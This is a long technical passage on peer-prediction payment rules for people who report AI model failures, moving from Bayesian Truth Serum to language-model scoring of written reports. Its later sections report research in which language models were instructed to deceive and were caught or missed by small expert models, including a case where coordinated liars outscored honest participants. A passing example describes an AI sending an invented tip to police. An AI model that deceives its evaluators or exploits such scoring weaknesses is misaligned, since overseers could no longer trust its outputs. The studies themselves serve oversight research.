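Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, set out the two parts of the score. In a large crowd, the *information score* for a verdict is

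ln(share who gave that verdict / average predicted share).

The average here is a geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms of the predictions. The *prediction score* adds up, over both verdicts,

actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share).

It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, so it gives reporters a reason to predict honestly.

The information score works because people's own signals affect their predictions. Reporters who see a problem expect more of the others to see one, and they know that reporters who see none will predict a lower share. So they expect the crowd to underestimate the share of "failure" verdicts.

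Take a real failure judged by a large, honest crowd. Of the reporters, 80% say "failure" and predict 39.3%, while 20% say "safe" and predict 5.8%. The average predicted share for "failure" is

0.393^0.8 × 0.058^0.2 = 0.268,

and the same calculation gives 0.663 for "safe". The information scores are therefore

- ln(0.8/0.268) = +1.09 for "failure"
- ln(0.2/0.663) = −1.20 for "safe".

If the case is safe, only 5% of the crowd flags it, and the scores are −0.25 for "failure" and +0.03 for "safe". A reporter who has seen a problem doesn't know which kind of case it is, but expects +0.37 from reporting "failure" and −0.53 from reporting "safe". A reporter who has seen no problem expects +0.02 from "safe" and −0.23 from "failure".

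A verdict can score well even if only a minority reports it. If 10% of the crowd says "failure" when the average prediction was 3%, each of those reporters scores +1.20. This gives people a reason to report things that most others miss, provided the crowd underestimates how many will notice them.

The Bayesian Truth Serum also handles the problem of several equilibria better. In the running example, honest reporters average about +0.05 on the information score, while people who all say "safe", and predict that everyone will, get zero. Kong and colleagues note Prelec's result that no equilibrium beats honesty on this score, although some can equal it. But honest reporters also lose points for imperfect predictions. If the information and prediction scores have equal weight, these losses exactly cancel the gains, and honest reporters average zero too. A network would therefore have to give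 the predictions less weight, and the advantage of honesty would still be at most 0.05 per case before scaling.

### Small panels and private beliefs

The Bayesian Truth Serum needs many reporters, and how many depends on the prior, which the network doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three reporters in which an honest report has an expected score of −0.45 and a lie has +0.30. Lying scores better because there are so few verdicts. The formula for small groups adds an imaginary vote to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so with three reporters the measured share of each verdict can only be one-third or two-thirds.

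In the running example, this makes "failure" look surprisingly common almost always. When a peer calls a case safe and predicts that 5.8% will flag it, the formula still puts the share of "failure" verdicts at 33%. A reporter who has seen no problem therefore expects an information score of about +3.3 for "failure" and −0.7 for "safe", so three reporters on this scheme would flag every case.

Witkowski and Parkes designed a version that makes honesty an equilibrium with as few as three reporters. Call them Ana, Ben and Carla. All three give a verdict and a prediction, and the network scores Ana as follows:

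1. It takes Ben's prediction and moves it up if Ana said "failure", or down if she said "safe". The distance is Ben's prediction or one minus that prediction, whichever is smaller.
2. It scores the result as a forecast of Carla's verdict. A forecast *y* earns 2*y* − *y*² if Carla says "failure" and 1 − *y*² if she says "safe".
3. It scores Ana's own prediction against Carla's verdict in the same way, and adds the two scores.

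If Ben predicts less than 50%, Ana doubles his prediction by saying "failure" and reduces it to zero by saying "safe". With this scoring rule, the expected loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the real probability, so Ana wants the adjusted prediction to be as close as possible to her own estimate.

Suppose Ana and Ben have both seen a problem. Ben, who doesn't know Ana's signal, predicts a 39% chance that Carla will say "failure". Given both signals, the chance is 75%. If Ana says "failure", the rule doubles Ben's prediction to 79%, which is close to 75%. If she says "safe", the rule lowers it to zero. Ana doesn't know what Ben saw, but averaged over the possibilities, "failure" earns her 0.84 on this part of the score and "safe" earns 0.61. If she had seen no problem, "safe" would earn 0.94 and "failure" 0.92.

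The payments are never negative, and the only extra work for reporters is making the prediction. But the rule works only when there are two possible verdicts, and it again pays more for lying than for honesty. Honest reporters in the standing example average 1.86 per case, while three people who always say "safe" and predict no failures earn 2.00 each.

These rules still assume that reporters share a prior, but someone who has spent months testing a model may have very different expectations from a newcomer. Witkowski and Parkes drop this assumption by asking each reporter two questions at different times. In one version, the reporter estimates the chance that a peer will see a problem, then reads the case and estimates it again. If the estimate rises from 9% to 39%, the network infers that the reporter saw a problem. The method needs only two reporters, and neither has to know what the other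 believes.

Many people would find it easier to give a verdict than a second probability. The other version therefore asks for an estimate before reading and a verdict afterwards, and the network combines the two into a forecast. The simplest way to combine them gives people a reason to distort their first estimate, because it also affects their later score. Witkowski and Parkes calculated the best distortion and built it into the payment rule, so that reporters no longer gain by distorting the estimate themselves. To use this rule, the network must know a minimum for how much a reporter's expectations differ between seeing a problem and seeing none. In the standing example the difference is about 33 percentage points.

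Both versions work only when there are two possible verdicts, and both require the network to get the first estimate before the reporter sees the transcript, perhaps after showing only the model's name and the task. The network can't get that estimate from the person who found the case or from anyone who has already read about it online.

### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Kong and colleagues return to the original method, in which the network knows the prior, and try to make honesty pay more than every other equilibrium. They first choose the scoring rule that maximizes honesty's lead over all equilibria except the two in which everyone always gives the same answer. In the running example, this rule pays $1 when two reporters match on "failure", 20 cents when they match on "safe", and nothing when they disagree.

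Honest reporters then average 20.6 cents per case, compared with 20 cents for always saying "safe" and 19.3 cents in the best equilibrium that involves random choices. But reporters who always say "failure" earn the full dollar.

To deal with this, Kong and colleagues fine a reporter whenever all the other reporters on the case give the same verdict. This lowers the pay in equilibria where everyone agrees. The fine doesn't change which verdict pays best or which strategies are equilibria, because the reporter can't affect whether the others agree.

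Honest reporters usually agree when failures are rare. On a panel of five, the other four give the same verdict in 79% of cases, nearly always "safe", so the network would fine honest people most of the time. The proof requires the chance of such agreement to fall below about 1.7%, which takes about 80 reporters per case. The fine would then be about 82 cents. Honest reporters would earn an average of 19.3 cents, while those who flag everything would earn 18.2 cents. The network could widen this gap by scaling up the payments, but few networks could afford 80 careful readings of every transcript. Rules that compare reporters across many similar cases don't need such large panels.

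Kong and colleagues needed at most 30 reporters in their example, where somewhere between 50% and 90% of people receive one of the two signals. Their proof covers only two verdicts and reporters whose signals follow the same statistical pattern. They also show that making honesty strictly the best-paid equilibrium requires knowing the prior. Without it, a network can't distinguish honest reporters who see few failures from dishonest reporters who see many and all swap the words "failure" and "safe", so it has to pay both groups the same.

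## Scoring reporters across many cases

Two reporters who always say "safe" agree on every case, but each would agree just as well with the other's verdict on a completely different case. Two careful reporters agree more often when they have judged the same case. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, built a payment rule on this difference. In its simplest form, it works like this:

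1. Ana and Ben each judge a batch of cases, with some cases in common.
2. The network secretly picks one case that both have judged, called the bonus case, and pays each of them $1 if their verdicts match.
3. It also picks another case that Ana judged and a different one that Ben judged. If those two verdicts match, it takes $1 back from each.

In the standing example, honest verdicts on the same case match 89.4% of the time. Honest verdicts on two unrelated cases match with probability 0.0875² + 0.9125², or 84.0%. An honest reporter therefore earns

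0.89375 − 0.84031 = 0.0534,

or about 5.3 cents per bonus case. If both always say "safe", they win the dollar and lose it again every time, so they earn nothing. Answering at random also earns nothing on average.

The subtraction removes the reason to hide rare failures. Suppose Ana has seen a problem and Ben is honest. If she says "failure", she has a 39.3% chance of matching Ben on this case, but only an 8.75% chance of matching him on some other case. A verdict is equally likely to be used for the bonus or the penalty, so saying "failure" earns her 39.3 − 8.75 = 30.5 cents on average. "Safe" would match Ben 60.7% of the time on this case and 91.25% of the time on another, so saying it loses her 30.5 cents on average. When she has seen no problem, "safe" earns her 2.9 cents on average and "failure" loses her the same amount.

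Ana should therefore say "failure" whenever she thinks Ben is more likely to flag this case than an average case. The network doesn't need to know the base rate or the error rates, because Ben's other verdicts show how often he flags. Unlike the original peer prediction, this rule also rewards the security engineer for reporting a subtle failure that only one peer in ten would notice, because 10% is above the peers' average flagging rate of 8.75%. But if only one peer in twenty would notice, the engineer again has a reason to hide it.

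Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, even if reporters differ in skill and change strategy from case to case. They assume two possible verdicts and reporters who are right more than half the time when they make an effort. If all reporters swap "failure" and "safe", they earn the same as if they had all been honest. But if there is even a small chance that each case has a trusted judge among its reporters, honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium.

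The drawback is that honest pay shrinks as failures become rare. If *π* is the share of failures, *h* the share of failures a reporter flags and *f* the share of safe cases they flag by mistake, two equally skilled reporters each earn

2*π*(1 − *π*)(*h* − *f*)²

per bonus case. That comes to 28 cents if half of all cases are failures, 5.3 cents at 5%, and 2.2 cents at 2%. A network can multiply the payments, but this multiplies the luck in them too. For a single bonus case in the standing example, an honest reporter gains a dollar 14% of the time, loses one 9% of the time, and otherwise gets nothing. If the results are independent, it takes about 320 cases for the expected total to reach twice its standard deviation.

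### More than two verdicts

Paying only for exact matches can go wrong when some verdicts are easy to confuse. Suppose reporters choose between "safe", "careless" and "deliberate", where the last two describe the model's apparent motive. Ana calls 8% of cases "careless" and Ben calls 7% "deliberate". If their verdicts were unrelated, this combination would occur in 0.56% of cases, but suppose it occurs in 2%. Each verdict then makes the other more likely, because both usually follow a real failure.

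Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, handle this by recording, for every pair of verdicts *i* and *j*, how much more often the pair occurs than chance would predict:

Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*)P(*j*).

With made-up but consistent numbers, the differences in percentage points might be:

| | Ben: safe | Ben: careless | Ben: deliberate |
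|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: safe | +7.75 | −3.80 | −3.95 |
| Ana: careless | −3.80 | +2.36 | +1.44 |
| Ana: deliberate | −3.95 | +1.44 | +2.51 |

If the network pays only for exact matches, honest reporters earn the sum of the diagonal, 12.6 cents. They could earn 15.5 cents by saying "careless" whenever they see either kind of failure, because the two +1.44 entries would then also count as matches.

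The *Correlated Agreement* mechanism counts two verdicts as agreeing whenever their entry is positive. Let *S*(*i*, *j*) be 1 if Δ(*i*, *j*) is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Each reporter's pay for a bonus case is

*S*(Ana's verdict, Ben's verdict on the bonus case) − *S*(Ana's verdict, Ben's verdict on their separate penalty cases).

Honest reporters now earn the sum of all the positive entries, which is 15.5 cents. No other strategy can earn more, because at best it collects every positive entry and avoids every negative one. A reporter who always gives the same verdict collects whole columns or rows of the table, each of which adds up to zero. So reporters earn at least as much when everyone is honest as they would under any other joint behaviour, and more than they would by ignoring the cases. Shnayder and colleagues call this property *informed truthfulness*. With only the verdicts "failure"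 and "safe", the mechanism is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

Reporters who merge "careless" and "deliberate" still earn 15.5 cents, so the network isn't paying them to tell the two apart. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no rule of this type can do better if it is based only on which entries are positive. They also checked how often verdicts overlap in practice, using 325,523 grades that students on a large online-course platform gave to each other's work. Every off-diagonal entry was negative for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of the questions with more.

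If the network doesn't know the signs in the table, it can estimate them from the reports. It splits the cases in half and uses the signs from each half to score the other. Reporters gain nothing by lying to change the table, since honest reports scored with the true table already earn the maximum. But estimating the signs takes many cases, and the number needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of verdicts.

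Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, return to paying for exact matches instead of estimating a table. They study federated learning, in which many computers train one model without sharing their data. In their tests, one participant reversed its contributions and damaged the shared model, yet received full pay under Correlated Agreement. That method estimates its table from the reports, so someone who reliably says the opposite looks informative. Under exact matching, a reporter in the standing example who reverses every verdict while peers report honestly loses 5.3 cents per case. Exact matching requires an honest majority and verdicts that are not easily confused. The second condition is easy to meet when the verdicts are "failure" and "safe", but the student grades suggest that longer lists of verdicts often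 won't meet it.

### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, give a general reason why such rules work. They propose paying each reporter for the *mutual information* between their reports and a peer's, which measures how much knowing one helps to predict the other. The best-known version, due to Claude Shannon, adds up

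P(*i*, *j*) ln[P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*)P(*j*))]

over all pairs of verdicts. It is zero if the reports are independent.

By the *data processing inequality*, mutual information also cannot rise when someone distorts their side of the data without knowing the other side. In the standing example, the reports of two honest reporters have 0.035 units of Shannon mutual information per case. If Ana randomly hides half of the problems she sees, this falls to 0.016. The inequality holds whatever Ben does with his own verdicts, so Ana can never gain by distorting hers. This property is called *dominant truthfulness*, and it is stronger than an equilibrium because Ana doesn't have to believe that Ben is honest. However, if Ben's reports carry no information, she earns zero whether she is honest or not.

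The original peer prediction fits this framework too. With the logarithmic score, honest reporters in the standing example average −0.26. A forecast that ignored Ana's verdict and used Ben's usual rate of flagging would average −0.30. Before rounding, the difference is the same 0.035. The rest of the score depends only on how predictable Ben is, which is why "always safe" pays so well there.

Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee requires many cases. With few cases, the network has to estimate mutual information from small counts, and the estimate for Shannon's formula is biased. Reporters might be able to exploit this bias.

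### Multiplying two determinants

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that a network can estimate correctly on average from as few as four cases. The *Determinant Mutual Information* (DMI) mechanism works as follows for two verdicts:

1. Ana and Ben judge the same cases without communicating, and the network divides the cases into two groups of at least two.
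2. For each group, it counts how many cases both flagged (*a*), only Ana flagged (*b*), only Ben flagged (*c*), and both passed (*d*).
3. It arranges the counts in a two-by-two answer matrix and calculates the determinant, *ad* − *bc*.
4. It pays according to the product of the two determinants.

Suppose each group has 20 cases. In the first, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 2, 1, 1 and 16, so the determinant is 2 × 16 − 1 × 1 = 31. In the second, they are 1, 2, 0 and 17, so the determinant is 17. The score is 31 × 17 = 527. If Ana had passed every case, *a* and *b* would be zero in both groups, so both determinants and her score would be zero.

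On average, a group's determinant is proportional to the determinant of the true probabilities. In the standing example, that is

0.0344 × 0.8594 − 0.0531² ≈ 0.027.

The two groups contain different cases, so the expected product is proportional to this number squared and is never negative. Kong illustrates this with two people whose answers tend to be opposite. Their determinants are −6 and −4, so they still earn the product, 24, and neither gains by switching answers to match the other.

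A distortion multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1. If Ana randomly hides half of the problems she sees, her determinant halves and her expected pay falls by three quarters. Lack of skill has a similar effect. When paired with a careful peer, a reporter who catches only half of the failures, with the usual false alarms, earns 36% as much as a careful reporter would. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, that reporter would earn 60% as much. Kong proves that average scores rank reporters by the quality of their reports if there are at least three informative reporters who err independently, even though the network never learns the truth about any case.

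The proof of honesty assumes that each reporter treats all cases the same way and that reporters don't coordinate. Two reporters who agree beforehand on a pattern of flags can outscore honest ones. A later result relaxes the first assumption for Ana. As long as the other reporters treat each case separately, she has no reason to let one case influence her verdict on another.

Four cases are enough for the theorem, but not for a usable payment when failures are rare. With two cases in a group, the determinant is nonzero only if both reporters flag one case and pass the other, or if each flags a different case. Two careful reporters in the standing example get a nonzero score on about one in 240 four-case batches, and about one in six of those scores is negative. To pay an average of $1 per case, the network would have to pay about $1,400 for each batch with a positive score and collect about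 $1,400 for each batch with a negative one. Larger groups help, but even among 20 cases there is a 50% chance that two careful reporters never flag the same one.

### How few cases are enough

Two papers from 2026 show how much of this difficulty is unavoidable. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, ask which measures of mutual information a network can estimate without bias, meaning correctly on average. They require that distorting a report never raises expected pay and that independent reports earn zero, whatever the relation between the reporters' signals. For reports with two verdicts, they prove that:

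- with three or fewer shared cases, the only such measure is zero for everyone
- with four or five, DMI is the only one, apart from multiplying the payments by a constant
- with six or more, others exist.

The rule needs four cases because expected pay is proportional to the square of the determinant, and each term of that square is a product of four probabilities. Expected pay from a fixed number of cases is a polynomial in the probabilities of the verdicts, and each case adds at most one factor to a term. (Logarithms aren't polynomials, so no fixed number of cases gives an unbiased estimate of Shannon information.) The determinant is squared because expected pay must not be negative, or a reporter would prefer to answer at random and earn zero. With two verdicts, the determinant is zero exactly when the reports are independent, positive if reporters agree more than chance predicts, and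 negative if they agree less, so pay proportional to the determinant itself would be negative in the last case.

The expected pay under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is twice the determinant. The rule needs only three cases because it assumes that careful reporters agree more often than chance predicts. That assumption will usually be reasonable for verdicts of "failure" or "safe", and DMI's stronger guarantee matters only if a peer tends to report the opposite of what they see. A network that can rule this out would do better with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which is simpler and less noisy.

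Aznag and colleagues also reduce the noise in DMI. For any fixed number of cases, they derive the estimate with the lowest variance, which doesn't depend on how the network orders or groups the cases. Letting the number of cases vary can lower the variance further, since the network can sometimes stop early. They also construct another measure, based on a quadratic scoring rule, that needs fewer than three cases on average, although some estimates may need more.

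*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the limits to longer lists of verdicts. If both reporters choose from *n* verdicts, a rule that uses a fixed number of cases needs at least 2*n* cases, and DMI achieves this minimum. A five-point scale therefore needs at least ten cases. If one reporter has a longer list than the other, that reporter's expected payment must be zero, however many cases they share.

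The proof first shows that expected pay must be zero whenever a reporter never uses one of the available verdicts. It then supposes that Ana has five verdicts and Ben has two. Any statistical relation between their reports could also have arisen if Ana had used only two verdicts and then scrambled them. She would earn zero using only two, and scrambling can't raise her pay. An expert who grades failures from one to five therefore can't earn anything under such a rule when the peer says only "failure" or "safe". The network could reduce the expert's grades to yes or no before scoring, but it would then stop paying for the finer judgement.

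The first step of the proof also applies to reporters with equal lists. If a network adds the verdict "sabotage" and no case shows sabotage, honest reporters never use it, and DMI pays them zero on average.

### When luck matters to reporters

All these guarantees concern average pay, but a reporter may care more about avoiding a week of low pay. *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* (Shnayder and Parkes, 2016) simulated several scoring rules on three million student assessments from the online-course platform edX to measure how much luck affects scores. Correlated Agreement had the lowest variation in rewards. Under every rule, however, students would have gained relatively little by making an effort, because peers often disagreed even when grading the same work. The simulation used existing grades, so it doesn't show how students would behave if the rules determined their pay,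 but it suggests that disagreement between real graders can weaken the incentives as much as rare failures do in the standing example.

A network may also tie scores to something other than money, for example by removing reporters whose score falls below zero. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that honesty may then no longer be the best strategy. In the version of Correlated Agreement they study, which averages over all pairs of cases in a batch, a reporter who always says "safe" scores exactly zero. An honest reporter with 20 cases in the standing example scores more on average but has about a 22% chance of a negative score, so anyone who fears removal would be better off always saying "safe".

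Zhang and colleagues look for rules under which honest reporting is at least as likely as any other strategy to reach any given score. Honest reporting is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whether they are cautious or like to gamble. A simple way is to turn the score into the probability of winning a fixed prize, as Miller and colleagues suggested for cautious reporters. But a single lottery adds a lot of noise, which makes the effect of honest effort harder to see. Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise by splitting the cases into groups, holding a lottery for each group, and averaging the results.

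For two verdicts they also propose *Enforced Agreement*. The network decides in advance how many "failure" verdicts each reporter must give. If a reporter gives too few, it changes randomly chosen "safe" verdicts to "failure" to reach that number, and it does the reverse if there are too many. It then pays for simple agreement with a peer. In a large batch from the standing example, with the target set at 8.75%, an honest reporter matches an honest peer about 89% of the time. If a reporter always says "safe", the network chooses all the "failure" verdicts at random, and agreement drops to 84%. In most of Zhang and colleagues' tests with two verdicts, this method responded to effort more clearly, relative to its noise, than the other rules with the same guarantee. That held even when the network required half the verdicts to be "failure". The guarantee doesn't extend to three or more verdicts.

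In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) argue that rewards should also be fair after the fact, and propose testing reward rules for both this fairness and resistance to strategic reporting. A network that uses scores to decide whose verdicts to trust would need both properties.

### When cases are not alike

Every rule in this section that subtracts or counts agreement across cases assumes that, before reading the cases, a reporter has no reason to think one is more likely to be a failure than another. Student essays on the same question roughly meet this assumption. The cases in an evaluation network may not, because they may include customer-service chats, coding sessions and hacking exercises, run on different models with different tools.

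Suppose half of the cases are chats, with a 1% failure rate, and half are logs of hacking exercises, with a 9% failure rate. The overall rate is still 5%. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a reporter who flags every hacking log without reading it matches an honest peer on 53% of shared cases and 50% of unrelated ones. That reporter earns 3 cents per case, more than half of what an honest reporter earns.

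Larger differences can make honesty unprofitable. Suppose a network mixes logs from the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, where 21% of runs went wrong, with safer material, so that reporters flag 8.75% of cases overall. A careful reporter who finds nothing wrong in one of the hacking logs should still expect a peer to flag it 9% of the time. Because 9% is above the peer's 8.75% average, the reporter earns more under the rule by saying "failure".

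A network can limit its comparisons to verdicts on the same kind of case. In the first example, a reporter who flags hacking logs without reading them then earns nothing, while honest reporters still average 5.2 cents. But narrower groups contain fewer cases, and the failures most worth learning about may have no close match. Reporters may also notice differences between cases that the network didn't use to group them.

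*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) adapts Correlated Agreement by using a separate table of probabilities for each case. When these tables are unknown, it estimates them from how often each pair of verdicts occurs on that case. This works for a queue with different kinds of cases, but it requires many reporters per case, which removes one of the main advantages of comparing across cases.

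Another approach is to estimate how reporters' verdicts are related while the network is running. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) start with payments that leave a wide margin for error and lower them as the estimates improve, while keeping honesty the best reply with high probability. Their proof assumes that the mix of cases and each reporter's skill stay the same, and that reporters think only about the current round. An evaluation network might have to start learning again after each model release, because the old estimates may no longer apply.

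## Scoring written reports with language models

The rules described so far depend on how often pairs of verdicts occur. But most failure reports are prose, and two people who read the same log will almost never describe it in the same words. Nearly every pair of reports would therefore appear exactly once, which is too little data to estimate those frequencies.

A language model can supply the missing probabilities. It gives a probability to each next word (strictly, each *token*, which is a word or part of one) based on the text before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole report. A network can have the model do this twice for Ben's report, once after reading Ana's report and once without it. Ana's score is then

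ln P(Ben's report | Ana's report) − ln P(Ben's report).

Suppose Ben wrote that the AI had sent an invented tip to the police. Without Ana's report, the language model might give "police" a probability of 1 in 500 at that point in the sentence. If Ana's report mentions a false tip about a homicide, the probability might rise to 1 in 5, which adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to her score. Her score falls for each word in Ben's report that her report makes less likely.

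If the model's probabilities are correct, the average score is the Shannon mutual information between the two reports, so Ana can't raise it by distorting what she saw. In the standing example, with each report reduced to a single verdict, two reporters each get +1.50 when both say "failure", +0.03 when both say "safe", and −0.41 when they disagree. Honest reporters average 0.035, as before.

### Sources, targets and experts

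*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses this score to evaluate and train language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question in free text. In each round, one participant is the *source*, whose answer is scored, and another is the *target*, whose answer is predicted. A separate model, the *expert*, makes the two predictions. Every participant serves as source with every other participant as target, and the process is repeated for each expert.

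Despite the name, an expert can be far less capable than the participants, because it never has to judge which answer is right. The expert reads three earlier questions with the source's and the target's answers, then the new question with the source's answer. Software feeds it the target's actual answer and records the probability the expert gives to each token. The software then repeats the procedure without any of the source's answers.

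Targets earn nothing, but participants don't know their role, so they have no reason to answer worse as targets. The design also pays experts the logarithmic score for both predictions, which makes honest forecasts their best choice. Qiu and colleagues didn't need this payment in their experiments because they used small off-the-shelf experts and assumed they would not try to deceive.

### What the two theorems require

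The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, which the network doesn't need access to. Honest answers and honest forecasts are then an equilibrium, and no participant earns more in any other equilibrium. The proof compares the expert's forecast after an honest answer with its forecast after a distorted one. The expected loss from distorting is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never negative.

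The claim about other equilibria holds only if experts adjust to the participants' habits. Suppose everyone in the standing example always says "failure". An expert that has adjusted to this predicts "failure" with certainty whether or not it has seen the source's report, so every participant scores zero. An expert that still forecasts as if the participants were honest would give each of them 1.50 per case, about 42 times the honest average. The three earlier questions in the prompt give an expert some chance to detect such a habit, but a network that used a fixed expert and left out those questions would pay people to flag everything.

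Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior the biggest barrier to practical use, and their second theorem removes it. Participants and experts may now disagree, as long as their priors are independent draws from the same population and the differences are limited in two ways. Under any one prior, seeing one answer can change the log-probability of another by at most *I*₀. And any two priors differ by at most *L*₀ in the log-probability they give to the same answer. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than *ε* by lying, with probability 1 − *δ*, if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

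(16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε*) × ln((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε* + |𝒜|/*δ*),

where |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. The score also has to average the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

If *ε* is a tenth of *I*₀ + *L*₀ and *δ* is 5%, the formula requires about 630 participants and 630 experts when the answer is one of two verdicts. Prose requires far more because there are so many possible answers. If an answer can be any string of fewer than 1,024 standard keyboard characters, as in one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, the formula gives roughly 800,000 of each. Smaller groups may work just as well, since the theorem gives a sufficient number rather than a necessary one, but the proof doesn't cover them. The proof also assumes that experts and participants come from the same population, which is hard to believe of a tiny language model and a panel of security engineers.

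### Small experts and deceptive models

The experiments used much smaller groups, often with four participants and one expert. The 37,079 questions came from existing tests in 85 domains, including mathematics, science, law and medicine. Qiu and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice questions to require free-text answers and used the answer keys only to check the results afterwards.

In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and one of the four was told to deceive. The expert had 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score, and this recovered most of the lost accuracy. The usual alternative is *LLM-as-a-judge*, in which a language model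 reads an answer and rates its quality. Training on ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters recovered less, even though that judge was about 50 times the size of the expert. The peer-prediction training had little effect on a model that hadn't first been taught to deceive.

Qiu and colleagues then measured how well the scores alone identify lying participants. They instructed some copies of the same model to be honest and others to deceive, and removed any caveats that would have given the lies away. Small experts detected deception better as the participants grew larger relative to them. Peer prediction still worked when the participants had more than 100 times as many parameters as the expert. The judges' ratings identified liars less accurately than random guessing once the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

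Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a weak expert relies heavily on the source's answer because it can't solve a hard question itself. An honest source therefore makes its forecast much better, and a misleading one makes it much worse. An expert that can solve the question learns little from either. The researchers found the same trend among participants from different model families, and with a model that had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to lie.

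The trend is uneven, though. When two copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered, one honest and one deceptive, an expert with 360 million parameters gave the honest copy the higher score on 79% of questions. An expert with 3 billion parameters did so on only 44%, which is worse than chance. Yet some large experts did well with small participants. As the expert, Qwen2.5-7B gave the higher score to the honest copy of a model about a fifth of its size on 81% of questions. A network would have to test candidate experts on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend, rather than just pick the smallest.

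Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Scoring all 37,000 questions with two participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, or 2 to 8 seconds per question. A judge rating one model takes 10 to 30 hours in total.

### High scores for wrong answers

An evaluation network also needs the scores to track accuracy, and here the results depend heavily on the subject. Qiu and colleagues compared each model's average score in a domain with its accuracy there:

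| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

On general-knowledge questions, the models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. Qiu and colleagues suspect that their method resists deception better in science and mathematics because participants' prior beliefs differ less in those subjects. Another possible reason is that the score covers the entire written answer, usually 300 to 1,000 words. In a mathematical argument, each correct step helps predict the steps in someone else's argument. When the answer is a name or a date, most of the words are padding, so a source can score well by predicting the padding.

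The results for individual answers are even weaker. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters, −0.04 with 3 billion, and −0.16 with 7 billion. A judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations are low when one of the two quantities can only be right or wrong. That could shrink a correlation but not make it negative, so wrong answers did score somewhat higher with the larger experts. On these questions, a network with a strong model available would have done better to ask that model directly.

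The other weakness is that liars can outscore honest participants when there are many of them. Qiu and colleagues put one, two or three deceptive participants in a group of four. With Mistral-7B as the expert, honest participants scored higher when there was one liar, but liars scored higher once they made up half the group. With the 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when there were two liars, and the results were mixed with three. With this smaller expert, a participant who switched from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same generally scored lower, however many of the others were lying. The liars hadn't coordinated, but they were copies of one model with the same instructions, so their answers predicted each other. The theorems cover only participants who deviate alone.

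These were also exam questions, not safety reports. People who solve a mathematics problem honestly will converge on its one right answer, but honest readers of the log behind the Philadelphia tip may agree on what the model did and still disagree about how much it matters. Their judgments of how much it matters probably resemble answers to the humanities questions, where scores were almost unrelated to accuracy. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the advantage of small experts may not carry over to today's much stronger models.

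### Asking whether two reports describe the same case

Some companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities to customers. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2026) replaced these probabilities with a yes-or-no question. An ordinary language model, which they call the *critic*, reads two texts and decides whether both come from the same source. The score is the share of same-source pairs that the critic identifies correctly, minus the share of unrelated pairs that it mistakes for same-source pairs.

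This score estimates *total variation* information, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often each pair of reports occurs and how often it would occur by chance. In the standing example, the best critic for bare verdicts links two reports whenever their verdicts match. Its score is 0.053, which equals the expected pay under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, so the critic extends their rule from verdicts to text. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) shows in theory that repeated runs of one AI reporter could replace peers.

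Total variation can never exceed 1, while Shannon information has no upper limit. Robertson and Koyejo argue that a bounded measure is harder to manipulate, and they support this with a theorem about what a network can safely conclude from a sample. Suppose the network has *N* pairs of reports and wants to be able to say, with high confidence, that the true information is at least some amount. With *M* = 2*kN*², where raising *k* makes exceptions rarer, the most that any method can guarantee without knowing how reporters write is

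- ln *M* for Shannon information
- 1 − 1/*M* for total variation.

With 100 pairs and *k* = 20, *M* is 400,000. The Shannon limit is then 12.9, however much information the reports share, while the total variation limit is almost exactly 1, its maximum. Two detailed reports could easily share 100 units of Shannon information, but guaranteeing that much would take about 10²¹ pairs. This is because a sample in which all the reports are different looks the same whether reporters are choosing among 400,000 possible reports or among trillions, and a manipulator could be using the smaller set.

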